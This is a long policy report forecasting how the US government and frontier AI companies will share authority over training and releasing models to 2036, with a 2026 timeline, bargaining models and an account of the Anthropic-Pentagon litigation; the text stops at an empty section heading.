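# Forecasting how governments and frontier AI companies will deal with each other, 2026 to 2036

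## The question, the parties and the position in December 2026

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Companies train a model by running a long computation over data on many specialised chips, and release it by letting outsiders use it. For most of the industry's history, the companies' managers made the decisions about training and release themselves. That began to change in 2026 in the United States, where most of the leading companies are, and the change was so fast that nobody can predict its outcome with much confidence.

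The question is who will have the last word on training and releasing the most capable models in 2036. A party has the last word if it gets its way in a dispute and can expect to get it the next time too. Such a dispute might arise when officials want to stop a company from releasing a model, or when the army wants to use a model in a way the company refuses to allow.

Governments care because the models can now do things that states regard as their own business. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company released it only to selected organisations. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts press reports that by June the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. On 5 December Anthropic (2026)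 and OpenAI announced jointly that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and they had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. A government in that position depends on private firms to tell it that these capabilities and weaknesses exist. It wants the capabilities for its own spies and soldiers but not for its rivals, and it wants time to repair its systems before a model is released.

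### The parties

Company managers still make most of the decisions, and they do not act as a bloc. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that when six companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, told reporters it was only "a start". Investors also have a great deal at stake. Basu put Anthropic's target valuation in its planned share sale above $2 trillion, and OpenAI's in a private funding round at roughly $1.4 trillion. Investors seldom decide on a particular release, but valuations this high depend on releases continuing and on officials not getting in the way. Cloud providers matter too, because they host the models. Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned officials in June about a way round the safeguards of Fable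 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The main parties on the government side are the president and the departments. The Pentagon buys models, the Commerce Department can restrict their export, and since the autumn a White House task force named the Super Intelligence Force has dealt with the signatories of the accord. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director determines which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers can then offer the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model. If the reports about Mythos are right, the NSA is also a customer for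 the kind of model it examines.

Legislatures could settle the question by statute, but Congress has not done so. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing, which requires official permission before release, without an existing or new statute authorizing it. California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier models. Pillsbury, a law firm, described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

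Courts decide whether officials have exceeded their powers. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of AI, a San Francisco judge ruled for the company in August 2026, and a Washington appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in September under a different statute (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Other states are parties because they train models, buy them, or can refuse them a market. In China, the largest case, the Cairo Review describes a method it calls "state steering", in which officials shape private AI firms through model registration, allocation of computing power, procurement and administrative guidance, and so have less need to seize anything. The European Union legislates for models sold in its market, Britain runs a government institute that tests them, and the Gulf states provide capital and sites for data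 centres. No international body has authority over training or release. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has raised the idea of an organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly with China as a member.

### Ownership, control and influence

People who discuss these outcomes often start with nationalization, in which a government takes over both ownership and control of a private company. In practice, a government can have one without the other.

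Ownership is a legal claim on a company's assets and profits, usually with voting rights. The US government owns part of the chipmaker Intel. Such a shareholding need not include any say over what the company makes or when it sells its products.

Control is the power to decide, regardless of who owns the company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public temporarily lost access to them. The government owned no part of Anthropic, but it overrode the company's decision to release models it had judged safe enough.

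Influence is the power to change a decision that still belongs to somebody else. Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". OpenAI was formally free to refuse. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the company had taken note of what had just happened to Anthropic. That is an inference about motive, but a reasonable one. These cases are hard to interpret mainly because influence often works when the party using it could resort to control instead. When a company does what a government requests, an observer cannot easily tell whether it agreed, gave in, or would have done the same unasked.

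### Five paths

The outcomes for 2036 fall into five groups according to who has the last word. The sorting is this report's own.

1. The company decides. Officials may buy, test and object, and courts may award damages afterwards, but nobody outside can stop a training run or a launch. On an ordinary day a manager would approve a release after an internal safety review, and officials would hear of it shortly before customers did.
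2. The government decides informally, through requests and pressure that companies are formally free to refuse. Staff would send officials the model and a list of proposed early users, then hold the launch until somebody in Washington called back.
3. A regulator decides under a statute, which sets out its powers and gives companies a right of appeal. Compliance staff would assemble a file on each model, and the launch date would hang on a written decision that the company's lawyers could challenge.
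4. The state decides as owner or operator, because it owns the company, holds shares with a veto over releases, or runs the programme in which the company works. Researchers with security clearances would work at guarded sites towards goals that officials set.
5. An international body decides, under powers that several states have given it. Inspectors would check how a data centre used its chips, and a very large training run would wait for foreign as well as domestic consent.

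A path describes the standing arrangement in the country that trains the most capable models, so one dramatic episode does not move a country to another path. A government shareholding does not either, if the company's managers still decide what to release.

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, described four possible worlds: American companies lead, the US government takes over, China surprises everyone, or governments and industry form a worldwide consortium. The first two correspond to the first and fourth paths, and the consortium loosely resembles the fifth. The China scenario concerns where the best models come from and leaves open who decides about them. The 2023 list has no world in which officials direct private companies without owning them. It includes heavy regulation only as part of the government takeover, together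 with nationalization. Within three years the United States was somewhere between the first world and the second.

Whether the arrangement is voluntary or amounts to licensing is disputed. The June order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and the White House calls participation voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, does too. Their agreement across political lines is some evidence for that description, although both rely heavily on the same two episodes, Fable and GPT-5.6. In July there was further evidence when CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the administration was also dictating which organisations got early access to new models. The companies had previously made that choice themselves, according to *The White House is now deciding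 who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

The second path seems to best describe how the United States handles the release of models with strong hacking abilities in late 2026. But companies still make the final decisions about training. None of these interventions stopped a training run, and the September accord mostly leaves the companies to police themselves.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

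- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs *Executive Order 14110* (2023), under which developers of powerful models must share safety-test results with the government.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's order.
- 23 July 2025: Trump signs orders on AI exports, data-centre permits and "woke AI" in federal agencies.
- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
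- 3 March 2026: Hegseth designates Anthropic's model Claude a supply-chain risk, a date that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes from the court's opinion.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos and restricts access to it.
- 21 May 2026: Trump cancels the signing of an order on frontier models because he dislikes the text, according to PBS.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs a revised order, with voluntary early access for the government.
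- 5 June 2026: Trump tells reporters that a public "partnership" in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing", in the account of Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department applies export controls to Mythos and Fable.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
- 2 July 2026: Altman is floating a 5% stake for US public funds in each leading AI company, writes Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times.
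- 8 July 2026: Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
- Early August 2026: The administration completes its framework for testing frontier models and does not publish it.
- Late August 2026: A federal judge in San Francisco strikes down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic.
- 25 September 2026: An appeals court in Washington upholds the other, by two votes to one.
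- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which the White House later lists as SpaceX) sign the accord.
- 1 October 2026: Trump has told Time magazine that the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, reports Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- 15 October 2026: The White House task force has adopted its charter, reports Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.
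- 2 December 2026: The NSA urges an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.
- 3 December 2026: The six companies agree with the task force to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.
- 5 December 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement on cryptography.

### Why ten years is a hard horizon

The United States will hold presidential elections in November 2028, 2032 and 2036. Trump cannot run again, so someone else will be in office for nearly eight of the ten years, and the winner in 2032 will govern through 2036. Presidents can undo their predecessors' executive orders, and Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months.

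Policy has also changed direction without an election. Trump's earlier AI orders dealt largely with deregulation and state laws. His June 2026 order was the first to give federal agencies a part in assessing what advanced models can do, as the law firm Taft points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. On 21 May he had refused to sign a draft because he feared it would harm the American lead over China. Twenty-two days later, his Commerce Department put export controls on an American company's best models. A forecaster who took the president's stated views in early May at face value would have been badly wrong by mid-June.

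The parties also change. In 2023 Pavel and colleagues built their Chinese surprise around Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In 2026 the Center for American Progress named DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as examples of Chinese frontier developers. Such turnover is a problem for any forecast for 2036 that depends on the character of a particular company or chief executive, including American ones.

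The forecast also depends on how fast the technology grows. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that the International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that solar power would level off, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. At that rate an industry becomes about nine times as large in ten years, so a forecaster who assumes a plateau ends up too low by a factor of about nine. Some trends do level off, and the solar case does not show that AI's growth will continue, but it does show that an assumption that looks cautious can produce a large error over a decade.

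AI may also start to drive its own progress. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. An essay in the Cairo Review had suggested in June that models able to improve themselves without human help might be less than a year away, though it warned that this point has no clear definition and would not arrive at a single moment. The essay also forecast that American companies would stay in private hands under growing state direction, unless a sudden jump in capability changed that. If these forecasts of AI progress are even roughly right, most of the decade to 2036 will come after an unprecedented change, and governments' past handling of railways, telephones or nuclear power becomes a weaker guide. If the change comes ten years later than forecast,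 there will be time for ordinary politics, and statutes and regulators become more likely. Any forecast about institutions in 2036 therefore includes a forecast, stated or not, about the speed of AI progress.

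## What gives governments and companies power over each other

Many separate disputes over contracts, permits, tests and launches will shape the path a country takes. In each dispute, each side has things the other wants and can threaten to withhold them. The outcome depends a good deal on what each side would have if the talks failed.

### What governments hold

Companies depend on laws made by governments, even for their existence. The Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces an argument by Harvard international relations professor Stephen Walt that corporations have even basic privileges such as limited liability only because governments granted them.

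Governments also buy AI services, issue building permits, and have a say over land, water and grid connections. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier company, describes how officials could use such powers without seizing anything. They could press chip suppliers to serve cooperative companies first, or speed up or slow down visa renewals for foreign researchers. They could guarantee a struggling company's loans in return for board seats, or require security clearances for some kinds of research and exempt the companies they favour.

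Export rules can affect customers at home as well as abroad. The June order against Anthropic barred foreign nationals inside the United States, and everyone outside it, from using Fable. Anthropic took this to mean it had to shut the model down, according to the Oman Observer's *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that businesses using the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, not the platforms.

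Legitimacy also gives governments power over companies. Walt observes that after a terrorist attack or a financial crash, people turn to the government, not the head of Apple. A company that defies an elected government has to persuade its customers and staff that its reasons are better than the government's.

Governments do not always use the powers they have. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the controls (Chesterman, 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?*).

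### What companies hold

Companies can build the best models, and no government has yet shown that it could do so without them. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Officials often have to learn what a model can do from the people who made it, partly because governments cannot match the industry's salaries, according to Pavel and colleagues. They suggested that governments could offer companies economic incentives in exchange for influence.

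Skilled staff are an unusual asset because nobody owns them. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers there can change companies freely. jhallard adds that many of the most important researchers are already rich and care more about the mission than about another million dollars. A government can force out a chief executive but cannot make researchers work eighty-hour weeks for the replacement.

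Companies also gain power from their users. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects AI to become harder to restrain as the economy, the armed forces and ordinary people come to rely on it. Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse, but thinks a government could still undo the growth of the companies' political influence. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worries that governments will lose the ability to halt AI development, and so was looking for ways that could happen. The point about dependence still seems sound.

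A company with many commercial customers can afford to lose a government contract. Moving to another country is a much weaker option for an American company, because most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres and the June order showed that the US government can also cut off a company's foreign customers.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies also try to influence the people who write the rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI telling the government that state AI laws could "undermine [U.S.] national security". Google asked for federal preemption, under which federal law would override state laws on frontier models.

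Election spending influences politicians mainly through fear. In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry developed the method of building up a very large fund and spending heavily against a few opponents, so that other politicians would be afraid to oppose it. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes much of the crypto committees' leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of their dominance. The committees protect their reputation for dominance by also spending fairly small sums on candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the main crypto committee, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

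AI companies and investors copied the method in 2026 by funding super PACs. These committees may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The most it spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million, in support of a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested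 general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The money did have some effect. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier models, in a Democratic House primary, and he lost. But the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not clearly gain an ally. These results give politicians less reason to fear the industry than they had in 2025. The industry may have lost less influence when it lobbies on technical details that few voters follow, though election results are poor evidence about that.

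### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties would divide the benefits of an agreement. The rule starts from each party's disagreement payoff, which is what that party gets if negotiations fail. If the total value of an agreement is greater than the sum of the two disagreement payoffs, the parties can share the difference.

Suppose an agreement would give the company *x* and the government *y*, and their disagreement payoffs are *a* and *b*. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*). When the parties can divide a fixed total however they like, the product is largest if both gain equally, so each gets its disagreement payoff plus half the total gain from agreeing. Later versions of the theory allow unequal shares of that gain, for example when one party can wait longer than the other.

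The following numbers are illustrative. A company and a government are negotiating over the use of a model, and an agreement is worth 100.

| Situation | Company's disagreement payoff | Government's disagreement payoff | Gain to share | Company gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening position | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| The government makes a credible threat | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
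| A rival company accepts the government's terms | 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 55 |

At the start, the company has other customers and the government has no good substitute for the model, so the company gets three quarters of the value. The government then credibly threatens to cut the company off from some of its other business, and the company loses 15 even though the threat has not been carried out. In the last row, the government can buy from a rival if the talks fail. The company loses another 15, although what it would get without a deal has not changed.

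The company gets (100 + *a* − *b*)/2. Only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs affects the split, so a threat helps the government only if carrying it out would hurt the company more than the government. If blacklisting the company would also lower the government's payoff by 30, because government staff would lose a model they rely on, *b* falls from 10 to −20 and the split returns to 75 for the company and 25 for the government.

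Courts matter for a similar reason. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that a judge would block the threatened measure, its expected disagreement payoff rises from 30 to 45, and it gets 67.5 instead of 60. The split rulings on the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic probably affect other companies' negotiations in this way, even if those companies never sue.

### The obsolescing bargain

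Disagreement payoffs change over time. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described one way this happens between a foreign investor and a host country, which became known as the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has paid for a mine, it cannot move it. People in the host country learn the business, and the profits begin to look excessive. The government then raises taxes, adds conditions or expropriates the mine.

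The theory fitted the wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s, though even then companies could protect themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Anaconda got no compensation. Kennecott, also American, had built up allies in Chile and abroad and got nearly full compensation.

The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. It found that relative bargaining power did explain outcomes, but that manufacturing bargains did not inherently decay as mining bargains did. Almost all countries stopped nationalizing foreign subsidiaries within about five years of the mid-1970s, and Andersson notes that this seems to contradict Vernon. Power shifted in the opposite direction in the Mexican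 car industry, where the government was strongest when foreign car makers wanted to enter the market and lost power as local firms came to depend on them. Barnett expects something similar with AI.

Data centres resemble the mines in Vernon's theory. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* describes how states and localities compete for a data centre before the company picks a site, and how officials negotiate in a hurry for fear of missing out. The resulting deals can be very generous to companies. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* reports that Crook County, Oregon, which hosts Meta and Apple data centres, gave up $29 million in property tax from corporations in 2024 alone, while Meta had donated roughly $2 million to the county's schools over a decade. *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers* (Hochard and Bogus,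 2026) reports that communities have since begun to ask who pays for costs that appear after a data centre opens.

The terms for building data centres are getting tougher. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, took AI data centres off the state's fast track for permits and required enforceable commitments on power, water and community benefits (Fortune, 2026). In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But much of this makes new projects more expensive, while Vernon's theory is about projects already built. A company can't move a finished data centre, but it can move the chips inside, which need replacing as better ones appear. A company that keeps investing therefore still has new investment it can withhold after it has built.

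Local governments, such as counties, can delay the construction of data centres, but this gives them little say over AI models, and they cannot decide which ones a company releases. A national government could use data centres to control releases, because most AI computing power sits in a fairly small number of large sites that officials can find and inspect.

Models are a very different asset because they are easy to move and lose value quickly. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a few, and the weights of the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In a scenario jhallard invented to trace the effects of coercion, the Pentagon forces a company to hand over a model and finds within three months that competitors have better ones. Senior researchers leave, investors become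 alarmed, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. In the illustrative numbers, suppose the threat also demoralises staff so badly that an agreement is worth 70 instead of 100. The company then gets 45 and the government gets 25, which is what the government would have had without making the threat.

Events in 2026 count against part of this scenario. Anthropic faced both the Pentagon's designation and the export controls, yet in September it was still aiming for a valuation above $2 trillion. Investors evidently thought the company could withstand considerable government hostility. But the government had not forced Anthropic to retrain a model or replaced its managers, so the effects of those harsher steps remain untested.

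The protection that staff provide may not last. Every frontier company is trying to automate research, and jhallard argues that a company run by 15 executives and a lot of software would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. A government might therefore gain control more easily by waiting. Barnett's argument about public dependence suggests the opposite, but both could be right, in which case the companies would become easier to command and harder to restrain. That would favour a government that wants to direct AI development over one that wants to stop it.

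### Companies as rivals of states

Some writers think the large technology companies no longer bargain with states as the weaker party. The best known is Ian Bremmer, who heads a political-risk consultancy. His *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) argued that states had been the main actors in world affairs for nearly 400 years and that a handful of technology companies had begun to rival them. The favourite example is from 2022, when Elon Musk's SpaceX kept Ukraine online with its Starlink satellites after the Russian invasion, but Musk then refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Bremmer writes in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind.

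Critics answered that states still hold the stronger powers. Walt pointed to the Chinese company Huawei, which suddenly lost access to the chips it needed when a government blocked their sale. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* observed that governments can break up companies, but not yet the reverse. The Starlink story shows that a company can decide an important matter when a government has no substitute for its product. It is weaker evidence about who would win a serious dispute, because Bremmer describes a failed attempt to persuade the company and no attempt to force it.

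By 2025 Bremmer had changed his argument. States had responded with export bans and industrial policy, and some technology leaders were now trying to capture the American state rather than escape it. He feared that state power and corporate power would merge. Wooldridge (2025), in *Tech bros are facing the end of the 'technipolar moment'*, replied that the industry's political influence was weak despite its support for Trump. After the government's moves against Anthropic in 2026, ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* argued that the state was instead capturing companies whose technology had become critical.

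The claim that companies rival states in power is much stronger for other countries than for the United States and China, where the evidence of 2026 seems to contradict it. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the two countries. Segal warns that companies could cut off a weaker state in a dispute over tax or content rules. So far, though, the clearest case of customers abroad losing access to a frontier model resulted from a US government order.

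Chesterman argues that states keep the power to coerce, while companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. This position fits the evidence best, and it would explain why officials in 2026 restricted releases but not training runs.

### Divided companies and divided governments

Companies find it hard to resist a government together. In the last row of the table, a company that holds out while a rival accepts the government's terms loses 15, but the rival does not bear that loss and may win the contract. The companies might all do better if they all refused, yet each has a reason to accept first. An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer could also break American antitrust law. jhallard expects companies to compete to be the government's most workable partner and to shift their safety standards towards what the administration in power wants.

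The companies have other reasons to distrust one another. Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a customer, yet what Amazon discovered about Fable's safeguards still reached the White House. In the New York primary, Public First, a network with significant Anthropic backing, spent about $15 million supporting the candidate the OpenAI-linked network was trying to defeat. Companies do cooperate when their interests align. Both OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have urged federal agencies to build the capacity to assess powerful AI systems quickly.

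Governments also have trouble making believable threats and promises. Segal notes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while its model Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. A government's threat to do without a product is hard to believe while it is using that product in a war. One agency also can't easily make promises for the others. A company that settles with the Pentagon may still face the Commerce Department, Congress or a state legislature, so it has less reason to concede much to get a settlement.

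A divided government can also hurt the company, because several agencies can each act against it. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department acted separately against Anthropic within about three months of each other. A divided government may therefore be quite good at punishing a company but struggle to get a lasting agreement from it.

### What the models leave out

People who believe that a certain use of AI could be catastrophic may refuse to allow it whatever they are offered. Bargaining models leave this out because they assume that enough compensation can make any outcome acceptable. Such beliefs are common in the AI industry. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety when that looked like a poor financial decision. Officials can come to hold the same beliefs. If a president became convinced that the next model might escape human control, the government would suddenly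 accept much greater losses to stop it, even though each side still controlled the same resources as before.

Personal loyalties can change quickly. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Trump return to office and received sweeping authority over the federal government. In the spring of 2025, Bremmer took this as evidence that technology companies and the state were fusing. Within weeks, Musk had left the government and was feuding with Trump in public.

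Elections change both who bargains for the government and what those politicians want. In November 2026 the Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' anger about data centres helped them in key races. Politicians in both parties had already begun to distance themselves from projects that their leaders had sought.

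## Military contracts and the use of compulsion

When a company sells AI to an army, it usually attaches a usage policy that lists what the customer promises not to do with the model. Most customers treat the policy as a minor part of the contract, but an army may see it as a supplier claiming a say over military operations. An ordinary contract can then turn into a dispute over control, as happened in 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

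Anthropic limits the use of its commercial models through training, software that detects and sometimes blocks harmful use, and its usage policy. Its controls over Claude Gov, the version for national security users, were weaker, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov's monitoring software could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the risk scores it recorded. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not directly see what the department did with the model.

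If officers and the company had disagreed about a particular operation, the officers would therefore have prevailed at the time. Anthropic could have sued afterwards, refused to supply the next model, or trained the next model to behave differently. The government eventually based its case on the last of these possibilities.

### From contract to deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human deciding on each target.

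In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law was not enough.

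Michael later declared that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports that Anthropic gave the court linked this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

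Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

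Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

### The designation

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, a defence contractor that invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, to choose between the military and Anthropic.

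The formal designation was much narrower. On 3 March Hegseth determined, under two statutes, that Claude posed a supply-chain risk in the department's systems. One statute let the department exclude Anthropic from contracts for national security systems, including as a subcontractor. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, on the law firm blog Wiley Connect, reports that Justice Department lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work. The lawyers also said that the designation under that statute did not stop contractors from using Claude as a tool to write software for the department.

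Many customers reacted to the announcement before they knew its legal limits. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about working with the company, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The talks continued after Michael wrote the memorandum of 2 March that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

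### Two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Congress had assigned cases under one of the statutes exclusively to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the second designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war.

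The final rulings came within a month of each other.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Covert sabotage or subversion | Any manipulation that could deny a function, whatever the motive |
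| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Justified by urgency, and harmless in the end |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

The two courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the statutes do not explain why the courts saw the government's motive so differently. Lin pointed to the attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and to the repeated complaints in Michael's memorandum about the company's statements to the press. The government answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the department acted only when the company refused a term. But Anthropic's restrictions were also about two years old, and nobody in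 the department had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Lin's account fits the announcements of 27 February better, while the D.C. Circuit majority's is more plausible for the narrower decision to stop relying on Claude.

The Washington case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate", which the majority read as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without bad intent. Anthropic said it could not access a model that the department was already running. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

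Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). She read the disputed word in light of the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive, hostile acts. Kevin Frazier agrees in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. This worry seems justified, because every AI company shapes its models through training, and on the majority's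 reading the statute could apply to any of them that refused a term the department considered essential.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The Washington designation was still in force at the start of December. Dropping Anthropic's products entirely would go well beyond what the designation requires, but lawyers at the firm Blank Rome had advised contractors to consider it, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

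### The best case for each side

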